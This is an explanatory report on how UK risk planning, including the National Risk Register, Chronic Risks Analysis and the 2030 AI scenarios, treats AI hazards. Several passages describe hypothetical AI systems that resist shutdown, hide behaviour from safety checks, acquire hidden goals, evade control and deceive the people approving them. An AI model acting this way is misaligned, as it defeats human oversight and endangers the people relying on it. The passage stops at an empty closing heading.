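# Constructing Reasonable Worst-Case Scenarios for Artificial Intelligence Risks

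## What a reasonable worst-case scenario is, and what it needs

A reasonable worst-case scenario describes the worst version of a risk that planners still consider plausible. Governments use these scenarios to prepare for emergencies such as floods and pandemics. Officials set out how badly an emergency could go, estimate how likely that version is and how much harm it would do, and check whether the country could cope. The United Kingdom publishes the results in its National Risk Register (NRR), first published in 2008.

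This method is hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The worst outcomes that researchers worry about have never happened, so nobody can measure how often they occur. AI also changes considerably within the few years a risk assessment covers, and specialists disagree about how severe the harm could be. Governments and researchers have proposed several ways around these problems. Knowing what the method requires for ordinary risks helps in judging these proposals.

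### Definition and purpose

The UK government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), defines the reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planners look beyond the most likely outcome because a country that is ready only for a typical winter will struggle in a bad one, but they also avoid spending heavily on events too remote to justify the money. They therefore need a plausibility cutoff, beyond which a version of the risk is too unlikely to plan for.

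A reasonable worst-case scenario is a case to prepare for, not a forecast. A planner who describes a pandemic in which half the population falls ill is claiming that a health service able to cope with that case could also cope with most of the milder ones. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, similarly described scenarios as significant but plausible forms of a risk that help officials judge its impact.

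The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers a representative set of risks, and officials plan for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of critical services. A hospital that loses its electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cut the supply. National stockpiles and expert response teams can also be used in many kinds of emergency. The government adds a further scenario for a risk only if it would have substantially different effects or need significantly different planning. Someone who wants a separate AI scenario therefore has to show that its effects, or the planning it needs, would differ in this way from those of a blackout or an epidemic with some other cause.

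### From the classified assessment to the public register

The NRR is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to follow the NSRA in structure and content, though officials withheld some material for security or commercial reasons. They also merge some of the most sensitive risks into groups and print only each group's average score, so an outsider cannot always recover the score of a single scenario.

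Each risk in the NSRA has an owner, usually a government department. The owner prepares the scenario with experts inside and outside government, collects data on it, and scores its likelihood and impact. Panels from industry, universities, charities and government then challenge the result. They look for missing information and for places where two departments have scored similar harms differently. The round of assessment that ended in autumn 2022 used 25,000 pieces of data, and separate groups each reviewed one theme, such as cyber risks, or one type of harm, such as damage to essential services.

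The owner's scores also have a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the assessment. The government shows this uncertainty on each risk's page as lines extending from a dot on a grid.

Since January 2025, officials have updated the NSRA continuously instead of in one large periodic exercise. Real events often prompt the changes. The July 2026 edition contains 95 entries, seven of them new, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. One new entry, "digital resilience failure", draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. The government also took account of the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal when it described a national blackout, and raised the loss of drinking water to the highest impact score after new analysis of the effects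 on other services.

A top score affects how the government oversees and plans for a risk. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, the UK government describes boards that oversee the catastrophic risks and can escalate problems as far as the National Security Council's resilience committee. The Cabinet Office has also written an internal plan for each of these risks, with indicative thresholds for when it would take over the response from the lead department. A hazard with no scenario has no score, so there is no obvious way for it to get such a plan.

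### Likelihood and impact

The government places each scenario in one of five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. The percentage is the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. The highest band starts as low as 25% because all the scenarios are fairly unlikely.

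Officials estimate the percentage differently for malicious and non-malicious risks. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they weigh the intent of possible attackers against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine these three judgements into one percentage. The time windows also differ between the two kinds of risk. When the government lengthened the window for non-malicious risks from two years to five, it explained that officials could assess them with confidence over the longer period, whereas malicious threats can change much faster.

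Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Officials consider seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They score each dimension on the scope, scale and duration of the damage, then combine the scores into a single number. The government's 2025 edition gives these example thresholds for three of the measures:

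| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Some of the casualty ranges in the original overlap slightly. The top category has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people and one that kills a million can receive the same score.

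The thresholds appear to have carried over into 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports, in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, that a new scenario of a cyber attack on a water company's control systems has a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, meaning up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. It also reports that a large digital outage ranges from 1% to over 25% in likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic in impact. The register includes this risk even though its range covers three of the five likelihood bands and three of the five impact scores, so wide uncertainty alone has evidently not kept a risk out.

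### What the historical record supplies for a pandemic

A pandemic is among the gravest risks in the register, and the government has published enough of the scenario for readers to reconstruct the main figures. In the 2026 edition, officials assume that up to 50% of the population has symptoms, and they rate the likelihood at 5–25% over five years and the impact as catastrophic. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the online entry that accompanied the 2023 edition, describes in more detail a respiratory disease that spreads without successful countermeasures. Half the population falls ill, 4% of those with symptoms need hospital care, and 2.5% of cases are fatal. The emergency phase lasts at least nine months.

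The totals come from multiplying the Cabinet Office's figures, which imply a population of about 67 million, of whom 33.5 million fall ill. If 4% of those who fall ill need hospital care and 2.5% die, there are 1.34 million hospital patients and roughly 840,000 deaths. Because each total is a product of separate terms, an expert can dispute one term without disputing the others. Someone who thinks a fatality ratio of 1% is more realistic gets about 335,000 deaths, and the scenario is still catastrophic by a wide margin.

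History helps to specify nearly every term of a pandemic scenario. Experts expect a respiratory pathogen, based on the pandemics that have emerged since 1900. Doctors have measured attack rates and fatality ratios in earlier outbreaks, so a panel can judge which values would be extreme and set the plausibility cutoff accordingly. COVID-19 showed what a long emergency does to schools, hospitals and the economy.

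The record also gives a starting point for estimating likelihood. By a common count, there have been five respiratory pandemics since 1900 (1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and COVID-19), or about one every 25 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a five-year window is about 18%, which is within the government's band. This is only a rough illustration. Most of the five were much milder than the scenario, so the figure is a better guide to the likelihood of pandemics in general than of one this severe.

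Even with a century of evidence, official bodies can reach different estimates. The UK Health Security Agency applies the same kind of scenario over five years in the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025). GB News reports in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or novel coronavirus pandemic above 25%, one band higher than the register. The agency may have had a milder pandemic in mind, which would be more likely.

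History can also narrow planners' attention too much. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, editions before 2023 used a scenario modelled on influenza, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. COVID-19, however, was caused by a coronavirus. The government has since made the scenario more generic and now considers several varied scenarios when it assesses a risk's impact.

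### Acute and chronic risks

The government classes a pandemic as an acute risk, a discrete and time-bound event that needs an emergency response, even though it may take a long time to end. A chronic risk is a continuous, long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and governments usually respond by changing policy. Climate change and the growing resistance of microbes to drugs are standard examples of chronic risks.

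The 2020 register included both acute and chronic risks. Officials then removed chronic risks from the NSRA, and the public register dropped them in 2023. Officials later explained that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, lasting problems. These problems now have their own assessment, the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA), which relies on futures and systems thinking instead of a score on the grid.

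Chronic and acute risks overlap. Climate change is a chronic risk, but the floods it makes more frequent are acute. The government acknowledged in 2023 that AI also has both chronic and acute implications, and in the 2026 guide it names AI as an example of a chronic risk. Whether that classification is right depends partly on the AI hazard in question.

### Three kinds of AI hazard

One kind is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, for example to write malicious software or to help make a biological weapon. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that attackers had used AI tools in a cyber attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which had taken some services offline (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Investigators had not yet established who was responsible.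 ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* adds that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

AI systems can also cause unintended harm by failing at a task or acting against their instructions. At the mild end, a system makes a mistake in a job where mistakes have serious consequences. A more worrying case is a system that pursues its assigned goal in ways its operators had forbidden. The extreme is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Burnham told the committee that the government's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

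Whitehall already had that worry in October 2023, when *No10*, a City AM article, reported on a government paper that found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Experts in the Government Office for Science thought such an outcome highly unlikely, because an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it and avoid being switched off. The government uses almost the same words to describe the extremes that a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out. On the intelligence yardstick that officials use for malicious risks, however, "highly unlikely" means a chance of 5–25%, the same band as the pandemic. City AM gives no percentage to show which sense the experts meant.

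The remaining hazards are slow social and economic effects. The government research that City AM described included a possible unemployment crisis, growing poverty, and an internet so full of fake material that people could no longer trust the historical record. The government also mentioned disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness in its 2023 register. These effects can cause very large harm even if no emergency begins on a particular day.

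Each of these hazards lacks different inputs. For misuse, officials have real incidents, known types of attacker and targets whose weaknesses they can inspect, but attackers' capability is changing quickly. ITPro cites the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber task AI can complete alone was doubling in under five months by February 2026, so an estimate may be out of date well before its two-year window closes. It is also hard to tell how much of the damage AI added to what the attackers could have done anyway. For loss of control, almost every input is missing. There is no past catastrophe from which to take a frequency, no agreed counterpart to the fatality ratio for converting an incident into a number of deaths, and no observed range of outcomes for setting the limit of what is plausible. It is also unclear which method to use, because the one for malicious risks requires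 a hostile actor whose intent can be assessed, and the one for accidents requires data. Slow effects leave more evidence, such as employment figures, but they lack a discrete event that could occur "at least once" in five years, and there is no dependable way to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changes an economy.

People who accept that these inputs are missing still disagree about what to do. The UK government treats AI as a chronic risk, as a minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament when asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Another approach is to treat AI as a risk amplifier, which makes other listed risks more likely or more severe and has no scenario of its own. Others want an AI emergency to have its own scenario and response plan, like a pandemic or a national blackout. Some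 researchers would rather model the causes that lead to harm and the probability of each step than base the assessment on one chosen scenario.

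## The case for treating AI as a chronic risk

Much of what UK officials can do about AI is the steady policy work that a chronic risk calls for, such as testing models before release or requiring companies to report large training runs. They have described AI's risks without scoring them, and written several possible future scenarios for planners to use instead of a single worst case.

### The 2023 register and the papers for the AI summit

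In its 2023 register, the UK government described AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change, drug-resistant infections, and serious and organised crime. The 2020 edition had treated organised crime like any other risk. Officials took it out once they had redefined it as chronic, even though they put its cost at £37 billion a year or more. Calling a risk chronic therefore does not mean the government considers it small. The harm does not have to come slowly either, since officials wrote that chronic risks generally, "but not always", take longer to appear.

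The passage on AI contained less evidence than the others. Officials cited 7,600 deaths a year in the UK for drug resistance and a measured warming of 1.2°C for climate change, but gave no measure of harm for AI. They acknowledged that AI's effects were uncertain, repeated a promise to set up a central function to monitor its risks, and noted that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety.

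In October 2023 the UK government (2023) published a discussion paper for that summit. The paper, which the government said was not a statement of policy, identified misuse, harm to society and loss of control as the main dangers. Two annexes show why officials found AI hard to assess.

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers on scientific evidence, consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. They disagreed about when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most mental tasks. Some expected it as early as 2025, some as late as 2070, and some never. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, estimates of the year by which human-level AI was as likely as not to exist ranged from 2040 to 2068. Officials concluded that numerical forecasting is a limited tool. Forecasts often overestimate or underestimate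 technical progress, and they can miss what happens when people combine several AI systems or when laws and public attitudes change.

The likelihood of harm also depends on future policies. The UK government noted that a new AI capability creates a new risk only if the strategies for managing it fail. A rule that delays a dangerous model, for example, changes the chance of the hazard itself. Forecasters, by contrast, can estimate rainfall without predicting whether a town will build a flood wall, because the wall does not affect how much rain falls.

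Officials listed loss of human control among eight categories of future risk and described three routes to catastrophe. An AI system might pursue its goals against human interests and resist shutdown. One company might gain such a lead that its model controls several key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. Or people might gradually hand over control until they depend on systems they do not understand. Gradual dependence fits the definition of a chronic risk much better than a system that resists shutdown, which people would probably have to respond to within hours or days.

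The practical advice in Annex A nevertheless favoured steady policy work. Officials argued that reducing the harms of current AI would help prepare for some later harms, and that focusing on unpredictable dangers at the expense of clear, near-term ones would be inefficient. This is sensible where the future harm is a larger version of a present one. For example, improving fraud controls now will help against more sophisticated fraud later, but it will do little to help an operator shut down a system that resists.

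The other annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, covers systems that create text, images and other content. Officials looked only about 18 months ahead because, they said, the technology was moving quickly, experts had no agreed way to measure and compare models, and the models could do so many things that their effects on safety were hard to assess. Even in that time, officials thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge.

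They did use probabilities within that limit, however. They judged it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, and on the annex's scale "unlikely" means a 25–35% chance. They also ranked the risks roughly, and expected digital threats such as cyber attacks and fraud to be both the most likely and the most damaging. So officials could attach an approximate probability to a specific AI development over a period slightly shorter than the register's two-year window for malicious risks, but they had difficulty looking further ahead.

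### How the Chronic Risks Analysis works

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA) followed in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced it using a new method because they consider "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" less effective for chronic risks. For instance, they could not assign a probability to an ageing population as they would to a single event, because it does not happen at one moment.

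The team consulted officials and outside experts, then chose 26 risks in seven themes. The document contains only 25 analyses because the one on end-to-end encryption was still under review. For each risk, the team gathered published research and asked experts from government and universities to challenge its findings. This evidence mostly supports the description of the present. To look ahead, the team used existing government scenarios and held workshops to generate ideas where there were none. Finally, the team used impact mapping to work out which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. It used the results to build combined scenarios that policymakers can test their plans against.

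The CRA also includes an exercise for organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design ransomware and companies try to hire more people to defend their networks, but a skills shortage leaves many of them exposed. The group keeps its most challenging scenario and works out the consequences after two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years. It then lists possible responses and chooses three to work on first.

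The UK government suggests starting with a brainstorm in which the group rejects no idea as too improbable. A reasonable worst-case scenario has a plausibility cutoff, so constructing one requires rejecting such ideas. Allowing every idea is useful for finding weaknesses that nobody had considered, but less useful for deciding how much money to spend on them.

### The AI entry

The CRA's entry on AI concentrates on frontier systems. As evidence of rapid progress, the UK government reports that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would be an eight- to sixteenfold increase each year. The figure comes from a 2023 review, so it was about two years old when the government cited it. Officials describe biased decisions, attackers who corrupt a model's training data, convincing disinformation, fraud, and the production of child sexual abuse material.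 They also warn that automation could reduce income tax revenue if fewer people work.

Officials think that in the short term, AI-generated disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who have lost their jobs. Easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could also help less sophisticated attackers. Officials are unsure how many jobs AI will remove or create over the longer term. They also say an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

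A diagram at the end of the entry connects AI to other risks. Most of these are chronic, such as organised crime and the dominance of a few technology companies. The two acute risks are a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The concern with the second is that someone could use frontier AI to design a bioweapon.

Officials gave the AI entry no likelihood or impact score, and they included no scenario for loss of control. The method explains why the scores are missing, but not why the scenario is. The Government Office for Science, which helped to write the CRA, had discussed loss of control in 2023. The entry comes closest to the subject in its definition of AI, where officials remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. An organisation that planned from this entry alone would prepare for fraud, job losses and cyber attacks, but would have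 little reason to ask who could shut down an AI system that its operators no longer controlled.

### Exploratory scenarios

The Government Office for Science discusses loss of control in more detail in a separate set of exploratory scenarios. These describe several futures, and planners use them to test policies without first deciding which is most likely. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* similarly describes four possible paths for AI.

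The office developed its first set in 2023, and the full account, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), came out in April 2025. The updated edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the team built the original set with the help of more than 70 experts. They started from five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that will strongly shape the future of AI and are very hard to predict:

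- how capable AI becomes
- who owns it and has access to it
- how safe it is
- how widely people use it
- how far countries cooperate.

For each of five factors, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative.

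The five scenarios ranged widely. In "AI Disappoints", progress was slow and investors lost interest. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" described rapid automation in some industries, and "AI Wild West" described many different systems that criminals exploited. The other two scenarios involved much more capable AI. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source agents caused accidents and helped attackers. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", a company released a system it called AGI. The system passed the agreed safety checks but might have been hiding some of its behaviour.

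For the edition of June 2026, the office worked with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. It also gave each future a score from 1 to 5 on every factor:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
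| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores describe conditions in 2030 and are unrelated to the register's impact scores. A 5 for security means AI is mostly safe, while a 5 for labour displacement means it replaces large numbers of workers. A few scores are slightly different in the charts and an annex of the same document.

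AI progress slows in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models almost as good as the best, and malicious use spreads. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person on most mental tasks. People continue to supervise it in Augmented Growth, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies replace their staff with AI, and unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts on almost every mental task. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and people have given it control of critical systems because they fear losing an arms race.

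Augmented Growth is the only wholly new scenario. It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose themes the Government Office for Science merged into Take-Off. The change made Take-Off much more pessimistic than its predecessor, Knife Edge, and the security score fell from 4 to 1. In Knife Edge, researchers worried that the system might be able to evade its safeguards, whereas in Take-Off it already has goals that lead it to resist human control.

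The slowest future also changed. In AI Disappoints, the systems of 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. By June 2026 the office considered that AI already operated with high autonomy. It cited tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Even the lowest capability score now represents AI substantially better than that of 2026. A future that experts found plausible in 2023 was out of date within about three years, and a single worst-case scenario from 2023 could have gone out of date just as quickly.

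The office assigns no probabilities to the five futures and treats such estimates as outside the scope of its work. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes and cannot resolve the uncertainty by collecting more data. Assigning percentages would also be difficult in practice because the futures are not mutually exclusive. The real future may combine parts of several, so the five percentages would not have to add up to 100%.

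Each future is also a very specific combination. If each of the six factors independently had an even chance of turning out as Take-Off describes, the chance of the whole combination would be 1 in 2⁶, or about 1.6%. This would be a poor measure of the danger, because a world identical to Take-Off except for lower unemployment could be just as dangerous.

### Testing a policy against five futures

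Suppose a health department wants to let hospitals use AI for diagnosis, provided a doctor approves every recommendation. The Government Office for Science wrote its future scenarios assuming no new action by the UK government, so a planner can add this rule to each one and see what happens.

The rule works fairly well in Slow Burn, where skilled people still have better judgement than AI, although public opposition may discourage hospitals from using AI. In Open Frontier, a doctor's approval does nothing to stop frequent cyber attacks, so hospitals also need a way to work when their systems are down. In Augmented Growth, people supervise most AI work, which seems to suit the rule, but many workers have lost skills and struggle when the technology fails.

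In the Transformation Economy scenario, people overrule AI less and less. Many industries have also nearly stopped hiring beginners. If medicine did the same, hospitals could eventually run short of doctors experienced enough to check the AI. Requiring human approval fails in the Take-Off scenario because most people approve recommendations they barely understand, from a system that may be deceiving them.

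The planner then looks for measures that help in more than one future. Regular practice without AI would be useful in Open Frontier, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so the department might start it now. The office also advises planners to choose indicators of which future is approaching. Here they might track how often doctors overrule the AI, since a steady fall could show that approval was becoming a formality.

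A planner who used Take-Off as the only worst case would see that a doctor's approval is a weak safeguard, and would probably spend money on ways to isolate or shut down the system. But that planner could easily miss the shortage of experienced doctors, which can arise even if the AI is safe. However, a reasonable worst-case scenario does give planners quantities to prepare for. Health officials can compare the 1.34 million hospital patients implied by the pandemic scenario with the number of beds they have. The AI futures don't specify a number of patients or the length of an outage, so a hospital cannot use them to work out how many staff or how much equipment to keep in reserve.

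The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each to more extreme but still plausible conditions. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to check whether the results were credible. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, warns in *Three Big Ideas #63* against focusing on the scenario that seems most likely, because the value of the exercise lies in finding actions that work across many outcomes. The department wanted to study the pressures that advanced AI would create, but by setting aside the two slower futures it came close to judging them unlikely, without giving a probability that others could challenge.

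### Rankings, sudden events and forced numbers

A risk without a score may get less priority when ministers compare risks. The register's grid lets them compare a pandemic with a flood, but AI is not on the grid. The CRA gives its 26 risks no scores either, so readers cannot tell from it whether AI deserves more attention than foodborne disease. The UK government describes the CRA as a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. Officials now update the NSRA continuously, which suits a fast-changing technology better.

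It is harder to show that AI risks have received less money or attention because they lack a score. Climate change and drug resistance have no scores on the grid either, yet in 2023 the UK government had a law on climate adaptation and a five-year plan against drug resistance. There are figures for the damage both problems do, though, which make it easier to argue for action without a score. The government has also partly closed the gap for AI. It now expects the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks affect the risks they own, and its science department keeps a separate AI risk register.

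A slow trend can also produce a sudden event. Assessing chronic and acute risks separately works for climate change, because floods have their own scenarios and scores. It can work for AI when the sudden event is a cyber attack, which the register also covers. It does not work for loss of control, which has no acute scenario of its own.

The government's own scenarios make this omission hard to defend. In Open Frontier, where progress has slowed, operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then accumulate resources and evade shutdown. The Government Office for Science concludes that AI operating outside human control could cause significant harm even if capabilities don't improve dramatically. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, job losses come in "large and sudden shifts" from 2029, although they seem a typical chronic problem.

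The office recommends that planners test their policies against unexpected shocks. In one of its examples, the agreed safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in every possible use. But the example is a prompt for discussion and does not describe the emergency that might follow. The Take-Off scenario also stops too early. The system controls critical infrastructure by 2030, and the office mentions severe or even existential harm only as a possibility for the years up to 2040. Emergency planners would need to know which services fail, for how long, and who has the authority to act.

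Supporters of the chronic approach can reply that forcing a number onto AI risk would mislead people more than leaving the number out. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, in the same band as a pandemic. Their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1.4%, one band lower. AI's place on the grid would then depend on the choice of formula, which adds no evidence about the risk.

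This is a serious problem, but the register's entry on digital outages shows that a risk with a wide range can still be included. The reply is most convincing for changes such as an arms race or a shift in the job market, which have no clear event to score, and much less convincing for a specific incident in the near future. In Annex B, the UK government estimated the chance that AI would fully automate hacking within about 18 months. Officials could similarly estimate, for example, the chance that an AI system escapes its operators' control within two years and stops a major public service for a week.

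## The case for treating AI as something that makes other risks worse

Some planners treat AI as a risk amplifier, meaning something that makes other risks worse. Under this approach, the officials who already plan for power cuts, water shortages and epidemics consider how AI changes each one, and nobody writes a separate plan for an AI emergency. The reasoning is that the response to an emergency is often much the same whatever caused it. Hospitals, for example, treat patients with a new respiratory disease in much the same way whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

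Treating AI as something that makes other risks worse lets experts build on scenarios that already have owners, plans and scores. An expert judging AI's effect on attacks against water companies, for example, can start from an existing estimate. This approach also avoids double counting. If an attacker used AI to cut off a city's water, and the register had separate entries for AI and water, officials might count the same deaths under both.

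The UK government combines this approach with the chronic one. In the CRA, it describes AI as a long-term trend, then asks the owners of acute risks to work out how that trend affects their scenarios.

### The rule in the 2026 register

That request has become firmer. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, told Parliament that the government "encouraged" policymakers to consider how chronic risks might interact with acute ones. By March 2026, Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, was saying that risk owners "must also evidence" the interaction, and gave climate change and reliance on global supply chains as examples. The UK government added AI to the examples in its July guide to the register. Owners of acute risks must now show at every update how chronic risks "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events".

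It is easier to estimate how climate change affects other risks than how AI does. The owner of a flood scenario can use decades of rainfall and river records to estimate how a warmer climate changes the odds, but the owner of a cyber scenario has only a few years of evidence about capable AI, and attackers rarely disclose which tools they used.

The published guide contains little of the evidence that owners must now supply. Officials' only example of AI's effect is cyber attacks, which they say AI can make faster, more efficient and possible for less skilled people. They do not estimate how much more likely or damaging AI makes these attacks, so a reader who sees a cyber attack scored at 5–25% cannot tell whether its likelihood would have been 4% or 20% without AI.

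### The entries added in July 2026

The Cabinet Office linked three new cyber entries to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Officials also added two entries on failures of digital systems, which matter more as the country depends more on them. The scores below for the cyber attacks come from Infosecurity Magazine, and those for the two failures come from the risk matrix in the UK government's guide.

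| New entry | Main effects | Likelihood | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers steal data from one or more shared data centres; restoring some information could take years | 5–25% | 3 (moderate) |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | A water company loses control of its systems; recovery could take several months | 5–25% | 3 (moderate) |
| Cyber attack on police systems | Police lose access to intelligence, and some investigations and prosecutions fail | 5–25% | 3 (moderate) |
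| Disruption to data infrastructure | Essential services and businesses that rely on the data face substantial disruption | 5–25% | 4 (significant) |
| Digital resilience failure | Communications, emergency services, transport and financial systems shut down | 5–25% | 4 (significant) |

The likelihoods for the three attacks cover two years, and those for the two failures cover five. Infosecurity Magazine gives a wider range for a digital outage, extending one step either side of the matrix score, so it was probably reporting the uncertainty around a central estimate.

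The government also added interference in the democratic process. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this could include attacks on election systems, leaks of stolen information, harassment of candidates and a worsening online information environment. AI could contribute to several of these, for example by producing convincing fake recordings of a candidate. The magazine gives no score for this entry.

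People could cause all of these emergencies without AI. Officials have responded to AI by adding and revising scenarios for attacks and failures, as they would under the amplifier approach.

### How AI can change an entry

AI can raise a scenario's likelihood, raise its impact, or make plausible a worse scenario that planners had excluded. The new entry on water companies illustrates all three.

AI makes attacks more likely mainly by making attackers more capable, and it also lets the same people make more attempts. Attempts on important systems are already common. Computer Weekly reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem between January and May 2026.

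Suppose an attack on a water company as severe as the one in the register has a 10% chance of happening within two years. If AI doubles the number of attempts and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If AI triples them, it rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Only the tripling moves the scenario into the highest likelihood band. The 5–25% band is so wide that AI could nearly double the chance of such an attack without changing the published score.

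The effect also depends on who the attackers are. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. States already employ skilled hackers, so a tool that mainly helps beginners would add less to the threat from states. It could still save skilled hackers time and let them attack more targets.

AI could raise the impact of an attack that would have happened anyway. For instance, malicious software that adapts to the defenders' response might keep a water company out of action for longer. A longer outage would probably harm more people, and if deaths passed 200, the scenario would move from moderate to significant.

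A worse scenario might be an attack on ten water companies in the same week. Few groups have enough skilled people to do this, so planners might reasonably exclude it, but they would have to reconsider if AI could do most of the work. Raising the score of the existing entry would not be enough. A plan for an attack on one company may rely on its neighbours to lend engineers and water tankers, but in this scenario those neighbours would need help themselves.

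Biological risks can change in the same ways. The register has three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. AI could make a biological attack more likely by helping someone overcome a technical obstacle, and it could also help an attacker choose or design a more dangerous pathogen. If the disease in the pandemic scenario killed 5% of those who fell ill instead of 2.5%, deaths would double to almost 1.7 million, but the impact score would still be 5.

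The previously excluded scenario might be the deliberate release of a pathogen in several cities at once. Health officials would have less time to prepare than in an outbreak that spread from one place, and hospitals would be less able to send patients to less affected regions. Planners who had excluded such an attack because very few people had the skills to carry it out would need to check whether that was still true.

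AI can also reduce these risks. Defenders can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do, and scientists to speed up work on vaccines. A scenario's owner therefore has to estimate the net effect, which could differ between entries.

### Evidence from a laboratory trial

These effects are much easier to describe than to measure. For biology, the most direct evidence is a randomised trial of 153 laboratory novices that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Of the novices who had help from AI, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

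These percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people in the AI group and five among 76 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. An increase of 6 points would nearly double the rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large improvement, but it cannot rule out a smaller one that would matter to planners.

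The researchers also tested only models from mid-2025, which were about a year old when the government published its 2026 register, and they studied only novices. Trained biologists can already do much of the practical work, and they might benefit more from AI's help with planning or with problems outside their specialism. A real attacker might also have more time to practise. This trial alone would give the owner of the biological attack scenarios little reason to raise their likelihood, but it would not justify concluding that AI has no effect.

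### Evidence from the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

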